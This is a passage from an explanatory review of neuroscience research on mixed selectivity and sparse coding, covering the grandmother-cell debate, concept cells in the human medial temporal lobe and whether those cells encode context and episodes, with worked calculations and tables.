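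A decoder could identify both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the responses. The difference between correct and error trials remained when Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the linear part from each neuron's response, but almost disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

This result links mixing to behaviour, but only as a correlation. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that factors unrelated to the task may have affected the neurons more on error trials, and they argue that nonlinear mixed neurons are especially sensitive to such disturbances. Distraction might therefore both lower the dimensionality of a monkey's neural activity and lead to more mistakes, without the lower dimensionality causing the mistakes.

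Experiments that interfere with the brain provide somewhat better evidence. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to decide whether to turn left or right, an exclusive-or problem. The experimenters used optogenetics, which controls cells with light, to find the areas in the back half of the cortex that the task depended on, and then recorded from them. Some neurons there responded to a single combination of remembered and visible cue, and a relatively small number of them represented the direction of the reward accurately. The mixing in this case was therefore close to one cell per combination. The interference affected whole areas rather than the mixed neurons alone, so it doesn't show that the mice needed those neurons.

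### Random connections are enough to produce mixing

A neuron that adds up its inputs and fires only above a threshold will often have nonlinear mixed selectivity. For example, a unit that receives F and B with weights of 1, subtracts 1 and turns negative results into zero has an activity equal to F × B. Tye and colleagues note that Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early learning network, already had a layer of randomly connected units that mixed the inputs for a simple readout. In model networks that switch between rules, random wiring requires on average only about three times as many neurons as a design made for the task.

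But if mixing is so easy to produce, finding it in the brain is weak evidence that it serves a purpose. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports simulations of a recurrent network, whose units feed back to each other, in which 99.9% of 1,000 units showed mixed selectivity. Tye and colleagues themselves call mixing almost unavoidable in artificial networks whose inputs carry different signals. The amount of mixing and its relation to errors therefore matter more than its presence alone.

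Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* that simple models with fixed random connections only partly explain the selectivity recorded in the monkeys' neurons. They reproduced its pattern better by rewiring the network with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. This suggests that learning shapes the mix of variables each neuron responds to.

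### Discrimination against generalisation

The main cost of nonlinear mixing is that what a readout learns in one context may not carry over to another. The mouse can illustrate this if we now write each variable as −1 for banana and 1 for strawberry. Let one neuron have activity F, another B and a third g × F × B, where g is the strength of the nonlinear response. A readout with all its weights at zero learns to output 1 for strawberries and −1 for bananas, but only ever after banana breath. If it learns by repeated error correction, its output for a strawberry after strawberry breath will be

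(1 − g²) / (1 + g²).

| Strength of the mixed response (g) | Output for a strawberry in the new context | Weight on the mixed neuron that solves the matching task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed neuron distinguishes the fruits after banana breath, so the readout learns to use it. After strawberry breath, its responses to the two fruits swap, which pushes the output toward the wrong fruit. At full strength, the mixed response cancels what the readout learned from the pure neuron. A weaker mixed response allows better generalisation, but the matching task then requires a larger weight on the mixed neuron, which also amplifies its noise.

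Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) analysed this trade-off for neurons that mix their inputs through random connections. As Orhan and Ma (2014) explain in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, mixing moves the patterns for similar inputs further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish, but it also separates noisy versions of a single input, which should stay together. Barak and colleagues found that the balance depends on the fraction of inputs to which each neuron responds. In the realistic cases they analysed, the best fraction was close to 0.1. This partly answers the objection, since a population can reduce the unwanted separation by making its mixed neurons more selective. However, it also favours fairly sparse mixing, which fits poorly with the rather dense activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

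Another reply is that the brain need not use one kind of code everywhere or all the time. Tye and colleagues accept that diverse nonlinear mixing makes generalisation harder, and say that linear mixed neurons support generalisation. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) treats random mixing and a minimal, structured selectivity as two models with opposite strengths, and considers how the geometry might change as an animal learns. A population might start with random mixing, before it is clear which combinations matter, and simplify later. If so, the dimensionality experimenters find will depend on how well the animal knows the task.

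### Recovering two objects from mixed responses

Orhan and Ma studied a different drawback, which arises when several objects appear at once. When two objects appear together, many cells in inferior temporal cortex respond at roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma asked how accurately a decoder can recover the separate objects from such averages.

Their simplest model has two neurons and two stimuli with values s₁ and s₂:

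first response = w × s₁ + (1 − w) × s₂ + noise

second response = (1 − w) × s₁ + w × s₂ + noise.

When w is 1, each neuron responds to one stimulus and there is no mixing. When w is 0.5, both neurons respond only to the average. If the noise in the two neurons is independent and has a variance of 1, the best unbiased estimate of either stimulus has a variance of

(w² + (1 − w)²) / (2w − 1)².

The variance is 1 without mixing, 1.9 when w is 0.8, and 13 when w is 0.6. At 0.5 it is infinite, because the responses no longer distinguish the two stimuli. Mixing shrinks the difference between the responses while the noise stays the same size, but the sum of the responses still gives the sum of the stimuli as accurately as before.

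In larger simulated populations, moving from no mixing to equal mixing did more damage than halving response strength or doubling the neurons' variability. The damage was generally greater for similar stimuli and increased with the number of objects. Orhan and Ma suggest that the damage from mixing may explain why attention works mainly by selecting one stimulus rather than by strengthening responses or reducing noise, and that it may contribute to people's difficulty remembering many items at once.

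Mixing need not be harmful, though. Suppose the first neuron responds to (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the second to (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Each neuron depends equally on both stimuli, but a decoder can recover them as precisely as without mixing. This works because a change that leaves one neuron unaffected has the greatest possible effect on the other. The second neuron needs a negative weight, which simple averaging doesn't allow. Orhan and Ma also found that random mixing with no restriction on signs performed very well, especially in large populations, and that even averaging did less harm if the weights varied from neuron to neuron.

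These findings are more of a problem for neurons that average similar objects than for the diverse neurons that Rigotti and colleagues described. But nonlinearity alone doesn't prevent the problem. Orhan and Ma tested a nonlinear rule that fits cells in a motion-sensitive visual area, and it too could severely reduce accuracy. The loss of accuracy depends on how much the two stimuli's effects on the population overlap. It also matters only if the brain needs to recover each stimulus, since a population that averages the stimuli is ideal when the brain needs only their average.

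### Spikes, neurons and the number of combinations

Mixed selectivity can also make a code more resistant to noise. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that populations of mixed neurons produce far fewer decoding errors than populations of pure neurons using the same number of spikes.

Suppose the mouse's brain can use 20 spikes for each condition. A pure code with one unit for each fruit and one for each smell uses 10 for the fruit and 10 for the smell. Two conditions that differ only in the fruit then differ by 10 spikes in each of two units, so they are √(10² + 10²), or about 14, apart. A mixed code with one unit for each combination uses all 20 in a single unit, so any two conditions are about 28 apart. If the noise in a unit doesn't increase with its firing rate, the mixed code is much less likely to confuse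 them. Both codes need four units here, but if each variable had ten values, the pure code would need 20 units and this mixed code would need 100.

Feldman objected that a code with one unit per combination needs too many units, and any attempt to mix all the variables meets the same difficulty. Twenty two-valued variables already have more than a million combinations. Spreading these over diverse mixed neurons does not remove the difficulty, because a population's activity cannot have more dimensions than the population has neurons. Laboratory tasks usually avoid the problem because they have only a few variables.

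Tye and colleagues reply that animals rarely need to mix every variable at once. If the twenty variables belong to two separate tasks with ten each, the number of combinations falls to 2 × 2^10 = 2,048. The brain would then need a way to select the relevant variables. Suitable connections could do this. Tye and colleagues also propose rhythmic changes in the excitability of large groups of cells, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how strongly particular cells respond.

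## Are human concept cells grandmother cells?

Mixed-selectivity neurons are hard to label, but some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, called concept cells, seem to have obvious labels, such as "Jennifer Aniston". Each one responds selectively to different pictures of a particular person, place or object, and sometimes to the written name. Concept cells look much like the gnostic units that Konorski predicted, but the researchers who reported them denied that they were grandmother cells, partly on statistical grounds and partly because of what "grandmother cell" means.

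### The recordings

The recordings come from people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes in their brains for a week or more to locate the source of their seizures, and fine wires on the electrodes can also pick up the spikes of nearby cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, worked with eight such patients. In a screening session, a patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had made a cell fire.

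The researchers recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were multi-units. A multi-unit combines the spikes of several cells that the researchers could not separate. A unit counted as responding to a picture if, between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared, it fired at least two spikes and its firing was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average.

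One unit fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a unit fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the response matched what the patient took the pictures to show.

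To measure invariance, the researchers tested how well a unit's spike count separated the pictures of one person or thing from all the others. Their score is equivalent to the probability that a random picture of that person or thing produces more spikes than a random picture of anything else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A unit counted as invariant if it scored higher for those pictures than for any of 99 randomly chosen sets. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, with a median score of 0.94. Of those 51, 38 were for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* adds that one can tell from the firing of such cells who is in a picture, but generally not which picture of that person it is.

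Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons not to conclude that each cell codes for only one thing. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. A short session can test only a tiny fraction of the things a cell might respond to. Since the researchers found effective pictures so quickly, each cell probably responds to more things than they showed.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because six of the eight units were multi-units, whose two preferences may belong to different cells. Quian Quiroga's supplement, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, describes a unit that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant and was recorded on the same wire as the Aniston unit. If the researchers had not separated the two units' spikes, they would have seen one unit that responded to both people. But the supplement also describes a single cell that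 responded to the Opera House and the temple, and also to pictures of Aniston with Pitt, which have no obvious connection to the buildings.

### The sampling argument

A short calculation makes the third reason more precise. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and each cell stands for just one of them, with the same number of cells for each. If a session includes pictures of 88 different things, the probability that a given cell's thing is among them is 88/20,000, or 0.44%. With 42 cells, the expected number of responsive cells is 0.18 per session, or about one every five sessions. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) analysed 34 sessions with about this many units and pictures. They found an average of 7.9 responsive units per session, about 43 times as many.

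However, the researchers deliberately chose pictures of celebrities, landmarks and other things familiar to the patients, rather than a random sample of what the patients knew, and familiar things may have more cells. If each cell stands for one thing, each of the 88 things shown would need 43 times as many cells as the average thing to produce the observed number of responses. Alternatively, these cells might keep track of only the things that currently matter to the patient. If there were about 470 such things, including all 88 shown, one-item cells would produce the same number of responses. Waydo and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the cells signal how recent or familiar something is and that this memory system tracks only hundreds of items at a time.

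Another problem is that electrodes miss many cells. Waydo and colleagues note that in one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons may be within range of an electrode, but researchers typically identify only one to five of them. A cell that fired only to its own item would be undetectable until that item appeared. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, suggest that there may be 30 times as many silent cells as reported ones. If so, 42 recorded units would represent about 1,260 cells, and one-item cells would be expected to produce about 5.5 responses, not far from 7.9.

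The number of responsive cells therefore does not rule out grandmother cells. Cells that respond to several unrelated pictures are stronger evidence against them, because a cell that codes for only one item would not respond to two just because the pictures were familiar or neighbouring cells were silent.

### A Bayesian estimate of sparseness

Waydo and colleagues estimated lifetime sparseness (a), the fraction of all the things a person knows that a cell responds to. They began by treating every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value according to how well it predicted the data.

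For one cell that responds to r out of S pictures, the updated probability of each value is proportional to

a^r × (1 − a)^(S − r),

which has an average of (r + 1)/(S + 2). For a cell that responds to none of 100 pictures, this average is 1/102, or about 1%. A single silent cell therefore cannot show that sparseness is far below 1%, even if the cell never responds to anything. To get around this, Waydo and colleagues assumed that all cells have the same sparseness and respond independently, and treated each session's cells together.

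Applying this method to 1,425 units from 11 patients gave an average estimate across sessions that 0.54% of cells respond to a given item, with values between 0.2% and 1% most likely. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, that is about 5 million cells for each item. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them, so the code is sparse but far from one item per cell.

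The estimate depends on the threshold for counting a response, and it rose to 1.2% when the researchers lowered that threshold from five standard deviations to three. They regard their figures as upper limits because the pictures were familiar and some cells were silent.

Waydo and colleagues' own check suggests a more serious problem. With a sparseness of 0.54%, an average session should have about 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 effective pictures, but the actual averages were 7.9 and 16.4. They thought their model agreed very well with the data, given how much the sessions varied. However, matching the number of responsive units would require a sparseness of about 0.24%, while matching the number of effective pictures would require about 0.49%. Fewer cells responded than the model predicts, but they responded to more pictures each, as we would expect if cells differ greatly in sparseness.

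### Two populations of cells

In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) tested the assumption of equal sparseness using data that Mormann and colleagues published in 2008. The data included 1,194 hippocampal units, recorded while patients viewed an average of 97 pictures per session. Magyar and Collins counted how many units responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on, then looked for the model that made those counts most probable.

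If every cell responds to the same fraction a of pictures, the number of responses per cell to 97 pictures follows a binomial distribution. The best-fitting value of a is 0.26%. The alternative model has two groups of cells: 7% respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 93% respond to 0.1%. The table compares both models' predictions, calculated from these rounded values, with the data.

| Pictures a unit responded to | Units observed | One population | Two populations |
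| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The one-population model predicts twice as many units with one response as were observed, and almost none with four or more. The two-population model fits well. It also shows that studying only the responsive cells can be misleading, because the less selective 7% of cells produce about two thirds of all the responses, while a typical cell in the larger group responds to only one picture in every ten sessions.

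Correcting for multi-units makes the contrast stronger. If about two thirds of the units are pairs of cells, the very selective group grows to 96% of hippocampal cells and its sparseness falls to 0.06%. The model also fits the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input, but fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly. The two groups need not be different types of cell. Magyar and Collins suggest that a cell that rarely responds to famous people might respond much more often to music. The data also cannot distinguish two sharply defined groups from a wider spread of sparseness within each.

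Even 0.1% of 20,000 things is 20 things per cell. But a cell might respond to 20 pictures and still stand for one concept, if each picture brings several concepts to mind. Magyar and Collins express this as

sparseness = (concepts activated by a picture × concepts per cell) / total number of concepts.

They think 20,000 concepts is far too low a total, because people also remember facts and episodes. Multiplying a million concepts by a sparseness of 0.06% gives 600. If each cell stood for a single concept, a picture would have to activate about 600 concepts, which is a lot even if a picture of Aniston brings to mind her programmes, her co-stars and many evenings spent watching television. If there are ten times as many cells as researchers detect, and the rest are silent, the figure falls to 60.

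Collins and Jin had earlier drawn a conclusion more favourable to grandmother cells from the 2005 data. Allowing for silent cells, they calculated that the very selective cells could distinguish 100,000 or more categories, enough for each to be a grandmother cell. They do not count the less selective cells as evidence against this, because grandmother cells would need a distributed code as their input. Their calculation shows that the data are compatible with grandmother cells, but it depends on the number of silent cells, which is unknown. Barwich objects more generally that showing grandmother cells are possible is too weak a test of the idea.

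### What Bowers and his critics disagreed about

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers published a long defence of grandmother cells in 2009, and two groups replied in 2010. Bowers explains in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that his hypothesis concerns only familiar categories, such as well-known people, objects and words. A grandmother cell, like Page's localist units, responds most strongly to one category and may respond weakly to similar ones. The system identifies the category when the cell's firing passes a threshold.

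By this definition, a cell that preferred the Tower of Pisa but also responded to the Eiffel Tower could still be a Pisa cell. Quian Quiroga and colleagues treated such extra responses as evidence against grandmother cells, so on this point the two sides disagree partly about definitions. The count of 50 to 150 items per cell is also weaker evidence against Bowers's hypothesis than it seems, because it includes every response above a threshold the experimenters chose, while his hypothesis depends on the threshold the rest of the brain uses. An experiment could still provide evidence against his hypothesis by finding that cells respond equally strongly to several unrelated things, because no threshold could then single out one of them.

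Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be pictures of the same person, but Plaut and McClelland (2010) point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that the estimate counts distinct things. If each cell responded to only one thing, a sparseness of at least 0.2% would mean that a person knew at most 500 things.

Plaut and McClelland's main objection is that "one thing" has no clear meaning. They imagine the piece of toast that Bowers had for breakfast on 28 February 2009. He had never seen it before, so he must have recognised it from his experience of other toast. A localist could propose a unit for toast in general, but breads and ways of toasting them vary, and some of these differences matter in some situations. Giving every remembered piece its own unit would preserve the differences, but a new piece would then activate many of those units together, which Plaut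 and McClelland do not count as a localist representation.

They made the same point about a tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers replied that McClelland needs a cell for that tulip only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and cells at earlier stages of vision represent the details. This answers the worry that the brain would need too many cells, but it means that the tulip cell represents only the kind of object, and a pattern across many cells represents the particular tulip. The cognitive scientist Max Coltheart objected that Bowers's definition was too broad. He argued that a grandmother is an individual rather than a category, so a cell that responds to a category, however narrow, cannot be a grandmother cell.

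Bowers also complained that critics test the wrong stimuli. Chang and Tsao, for example, claimed in 2017 to have ruled out cells for individual faces, but they had shown monkeys the faces of unfamiliar humans. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) argue that such results are irrelevant to how the brain identifies familiar things. The human recordings do not have this problem, but they come from the medial temporal lobe, which is better known for memory than for vision. Plaut and McClelland said the recordings therefore do not bear directly on Bowers's hypothesis about visual recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues likewise note that people who have lost parts of both medial temporal lobes can generally still perceive images normally.

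In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) proposed measuring sparseness instead of arguing about categories. They regard distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes as points on a continuum, and suggest that different brain areas may use different codes. But the conclusion can depend as much on the measure as on the definition. One common measure, due to Treves and Rolls, is the square of a cell's average firing rate divided by the average of its squared rates. Suppose a cell fires 30 spikes to one picture out of 1,000, one spike to half of the others and three to the rest. It responds strongly to only 0.1% of the pictures, yet its Treves–Rolls measure is about 0.70, which suggests a very dense code. Magyar and Collins show that small variations in a cell's background firing can dominate this measure, and they think this may help explain why it gave an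 average of 0.34 for cells in the monkey hippocampus.

A code can also be localist for one kind of item and distributed for another. In the interactive activation model, for example, the letter units are a localist code for letters and a distributed code for words. The hippocampus may also combine the two kinds of code. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analyses 721 neurons from 24 people and reports that the neurons encode broad categories of picture as a population. This finding is compatible with other cells' selectivity for individual people.

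### From "fires to" to "stands for"

Bowers had written that the critical question is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, not whether it "responds to" more than one. Plaut and McClelland objected that he never defined "codes for", and suggested that he meant where knowledge is stored. For example, removing the unit for "time" from the interactive activation model removes the model's knowledge that "time" is a word, even though the word also activates many other units. On this reading, recordings alone cannot settle the question, because they show when a cell fires but not what depends on its firing.

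Researchers can at least use recordings to test whether they have identified the right concept. Collins and Jin point out that a cell that fires to pictures of one person might stand for a remembered episode involving that person. If so, it should also respond to other parts of the episode. Magyar and Collins mention that the Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series, so the cell may have stood for something like the series or an episode of it. If the things that activate a cell usually turn out to be related, a broader concept could explain all its responses. The cell that responded to the Opera House and to Aniston with Pitt is harder to explain this way, unless the patient associated them. Researchers have since tested more systematically how far context and similarity affect these cells.

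Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective cells exist but doubt that they do anything important. They compare such a cell to a coloured light on a food-serving machine that shows which dish is coming but has no effect on the dish. They describe three ways in which a grandmother cell might connect to the cells that control behaviour:

- It might have no onward connections, in which case losing it would make no difference.
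- It might be the main route by which a distributed code affects behaviour, in which case losing all the grandmother cells would prevent recognition of the grandmother and nothing else.
- It might contribute alongside the distributed code, in which case losing it would make little or no difference. Thomas and French think this is the likeliest arrangement.

Their first piece of evidence is a 2002 study by Thomas and colleagues of 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that were sorting pictures into trees and non-trees. The researchers trained an artificial network to tell from these neurons' responses which kind of picture a monkey had seen, and it was right 83% of the time. Removing the 57 neurons that responded to only one of the two categories did not significantly reduce its accuracy, while removing 49 neurons that were more broadly tuned reduced it a great deal.

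The selective neurons' information was redundant for the artificial network, but the monkey's brain may use these neurons differently. None of them responded to every picture in its preferred category, so they lacked the invariance that a grandmother cell for trees would need.

Thomas and French also point out that they know of no patient who has lost the ability to recognise just one familiar person or object. A review of 79 patients with selective losses of knowledge found that they lost whole categories, such as animals or fruit and vegetables. This is evidence against all the cells for one person being in one place. But the Aniston and Bryant cells were close enough together for one wire to record both. If the cells for different people are intermingled, no stroke or injury would destroy only the cells for one person, so we would not expect such patients even if every cell stood for one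 person.

A stronger test would be to switch off just the cells that respond to one person and see whether only recognition or memory of that person suffers. The number of cells makes this very difficult. Waydo and colleagues estimate that about 5 million cells respond to each person, and that the same cells also respond to dozens of other things. If they are right, silencing all of these cells should also slightly impair many other memories, whereas silencing true grandmother cells should impair only the memory of that person.

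## Do concept cells carry context and degrees of similarity?

A concept cell that fires to every picture of one actress might stand for her or for an episode involving her. To tell which, researchers can put the same person into different episodes. A cell that stands for the person should respond the same way in each, while a cell that fires to the person in only one episode has a conjunctive code, meaning that it represents the combination of person and episode. Conjunctive coding would be unsurprising, because hippocampal cells in rodents and monkeys usually change their responses when experimenters change the animal's surroundings or task.

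Researchers have also asked whether concept cells are either on or off, or fire more strongly the more a picture resembles the one that excites them most. Graded firing would make them more like the tuned cells of visual cortex, and possibly part of a coarse code.

### One person in two stories

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, taught short stories to nine epilepsy patients while recording 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala. The researchers chose two people for each of 16 sessions and two places for each of the other five. At least one of each pair had already made a cell fire. They wrote two stories about each person or place, and every story had a time, a place, a person and an action. In one, the patient visits the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who likes the patient's shirt.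 After learning the stories, the patients saw only the picture for the time and had to recall the rest aloud. They went through the stories 10 to 15 times.

While the patients were learning, 33 units responded more to one of the two people or places, and only one of these units changed its response with the story. Rey and colleagues could analyse 22 of the 33 during recall, when the patients saw no picture of the person. Sixteen still responded differently to the two people, and none responded differently to the stories. A decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person 84% of the time during learning but the story only 46% of the time, with chance at 50% for both.

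None of the other 704 units distinguished between the stories during learning. At the 1% threshold that Rey and colleagues used, about seven should have passed by chance, so the test may have been stricter than that threshold implies.

The experiment was large enough to find conjunctive cells if they were as common as concept cells. Waydo and colleagues' data suggest that between 0.24% and 0.54% of cells respond to a given familiar item. If each story had its own cells, and a similar share of cells responded to each story, then with 737 units and four stories per session, 7 to 16 units should have fired in only one story. If such cells were ten times rarer, only about one would be expected, and the experiment could easily have missed them.

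The contrast with animals is also less direct than it seems. The patients stayed in the same hospital room and followed stories on a laptop, which may change the context less than moving an animal to new surroundings. Rey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the species on the same task. They suggest that if the difference is real, language might explain it by giving the human hippocampus input about what a stimulus means rather than how it looks.

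### Can separate cells store an episode?

Rey and colleagues propose that people remember an episode by activating the cells for its person and its place together. This could explain why hippocampal activity in brain scans depends on context even though the activity of single cells doesn't. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that the activity of concept cells during sleep reflected the contents of a story the patients had learned but not the order of its events, which fits this proposal.

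Links between pairs of cells are not always enough to store an episode. Suppose someone ate fish with Ann in Paris, soup with Ann in Rome, soup with Bob in Paris and fish with Bob in Rome. The cells for Ann and the cells for Paris are each linked to both dishes, so activating them together supports fish and soup equally. This is the exclusive-or problem again, and a cell for the combination of Ann and Paris would solve it. Rey and colleagues' patients did not face this problem, because each story had its own time, which identified it. They could have remembered the stories without any conjunctive cells, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when memories overlap more.

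### When the context is a question

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the context changed what patients had to do. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?". The patient then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that best answered the question. They recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients and looked for effects of the picture and the question while a picture was on the screen.

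The picture affected 597 neurons and the question affected 200, including 73 affected by both. For 50 neurons, the effect of the picture depended on the question. By chance, each kind of effect should have appeared in only about three neurons. One neuron fired to a biscuit whatever the question. Another fired to all the pictures, but only after the question "Older?", and a third fired to a train, but only after "Brighter?".

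The count of 597 picture neurons is a poor guide to how common such neurons are, because the researchers had chosen pictures that were likely to produce responses. It is more informative that 524 of the 597, or 88%, showed no overall effect of the question. The remaining 12% does not clearly conflict with the story experiment, where only one unit out of 33 was sensitive to context. If each of those units had a 12% chance of being sensitive, the chance of finding no more than one would be about 8%. Questions may also affect cells more than stories do, because they determine which properties of a picture matter.

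Conjunctive effects were real but small. Bausch and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each neuron's firing could be explained by the picture, the question and their interaction. The averages were 0.114 for the picture, 0.059 for the question and 0.036 for the interaction, compared with 0.034 for shuffled data in each case. The neurons in this task therefore mostly had pure or linear mixed selectivity, unlike the monkeys' prefrontal neurons. As we would expect from such a code, readouts trained in one situation also worked in others. A decoder trained to identify the question during some pictures was right 76% of the time during other pictures, when chance was 20%.

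This result fits the localist view of picture neurons, because most of them kept the same preference whatever the task. But the hippocampus, where conjunctive coding is most expected, had the largest share of conjunctive neurons, at 2.3%. Among hippocampal neurons that responded to pictures, the share was 10%. Even this minority may be enough to separate memories that pairwise links would confuse.

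Bausch and colleagues also found a possible link between the separate populations. When picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex fired, question neurons in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and persisted afterwards, which suggests that the task may have strengthened connections between the neurons. The evidence comes from only 40 pairs of neurons in four patients.

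*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) reports on 61 concept cells recorded while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of them also fired, after a delay, to a non-preferred picture, but only when the patient had to compare it with the cell's preferred one. Their firing seems to have followed what the patient was thinking about. An experimenter who looked only at the picture on the screen might wrongly conclude that such a cell stood for two things.

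### The evidence for episode cells

Other researchers report human neurons that do represent single episodes. *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (2023) describes recordings from 30 people in which individual neurons represented the combination of elements in an episode through either their firing rate or spike timing. Such neurons appeared only in the hippocampus.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, doubt this conclusion. They object that the evidence compares learning and recall on only one trial per episode, so nobody knows how reliable the responses are. They add that a person might think of the same concept both times, in which case an ordinary concept cell would fire during both learning and recall. To exclude this, an experiment needs two episodes that share a person, which the story experiment had.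 Quian Quiroga led the work that discovered concept cells and co-authored the story experiment, so he is a party to the dispute.

That experiment has the opposite weakness, because its patients learned each story through many repetitions, whereas people usually remember an episode after living through it once. Repetition makes the responses easier to measure but may turn an episode into something more like a familiar fact. Neither experiment shows whether conjunctive cells store experiences that happen only once.

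Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for sparsely coded memories without trying to identify individual episode cells. They used existing recordings from 55 people who had studied a series of pictures and then judged whether each picture in a test was old or new. If a few cells respond strongly to a few old pictures, the distribution of responses should have a longer upper tail for old pictures than for new ones. They measured this by skewness, which is higher when the upper tail is longer.

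Across 736 hippocampal neurons, skewness was 4.17 for old pictures and 3.05 for new ones. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.070), but it was significantly larger than the difference in the amygdala (p = 0.049). For old pictures that people correctly remembered, hippocampal skewness was 4.82, significantly higher than the value for new pictures. The highest 0.25% of responses accounted for the visible difference between the distributions. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* had earlier reported a similar signal for repeated words, also only in the hippocampus.

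Concept cells could also explain Tallman and colleagues' strongest result. Skewness rose to 6.79 when they considered only cases in which a neuron's firing had increased from low to high as the person first studied the picture. That selection would include any concept cells for the picture, which would respond again at the test whether or not they stored the episode. The effect was absent in the amygdala, which also has concept cells, and this counts against the explanation. Even so, a cell that responds to an old picture need not represent where and when the person saw it. The result supports sparse coding in memory more clearly than it supports conjunctive coding.

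### Different pictures and different meanings

The first studies of concept cells showed each picture only six times, too few to tell whether a cell responded equally to different pictures of the same person. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed each stimulus 30 times, using three pictures, the written name and the spoken name for each person. Of 450 units, 35 responded. The table shows how often a unit's responses to two stimuli differed significantly, counting only stimuli that the unit responded to. Its last row comes from the group's earlier recordings of cells that responded to associated people, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton.

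| Stimuli compared | Pairs that differed in strength | Pairs that differed in timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two pictures of one person | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |
| Pictures of two associated people | 14% | 19% |

Most cells responded about equally to different pictures of one person and hardly at all to most other stimuli, which Rey and colleagues call a nearly binary code. A decoder could tell apart the pictures and names that activated a unit in only seven of the 35 units. Responses to names matched responses to pictures less closely, and many selective cells do not respond to names at all. In the sleep experiment, only 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the corresponding written name.

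The last row of the table is a problem for Bowers's theory, which requires a grandmother cell to respond most strongly to one person. In these cells, the responses to two associated people differed in strength no more often than the responses to two pictures of one person. The comparison leaves out any response too weak to be counted as one. But a cell that responds equally to two people cannot by itself identify either of them. It might still represent something they share, such as a film they both appeared in.

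*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) reports that concept cells respond in degrees rather than all or nothing. The study used a closed-loop search, in which a computer analysed spikes as they occurred and chose new stimuli according to how similar their meanings were to those of stimuli that had already made a cell fire. The cells' responses followed tuning curves over meaning, and the curves were steepest in the hippocampus.

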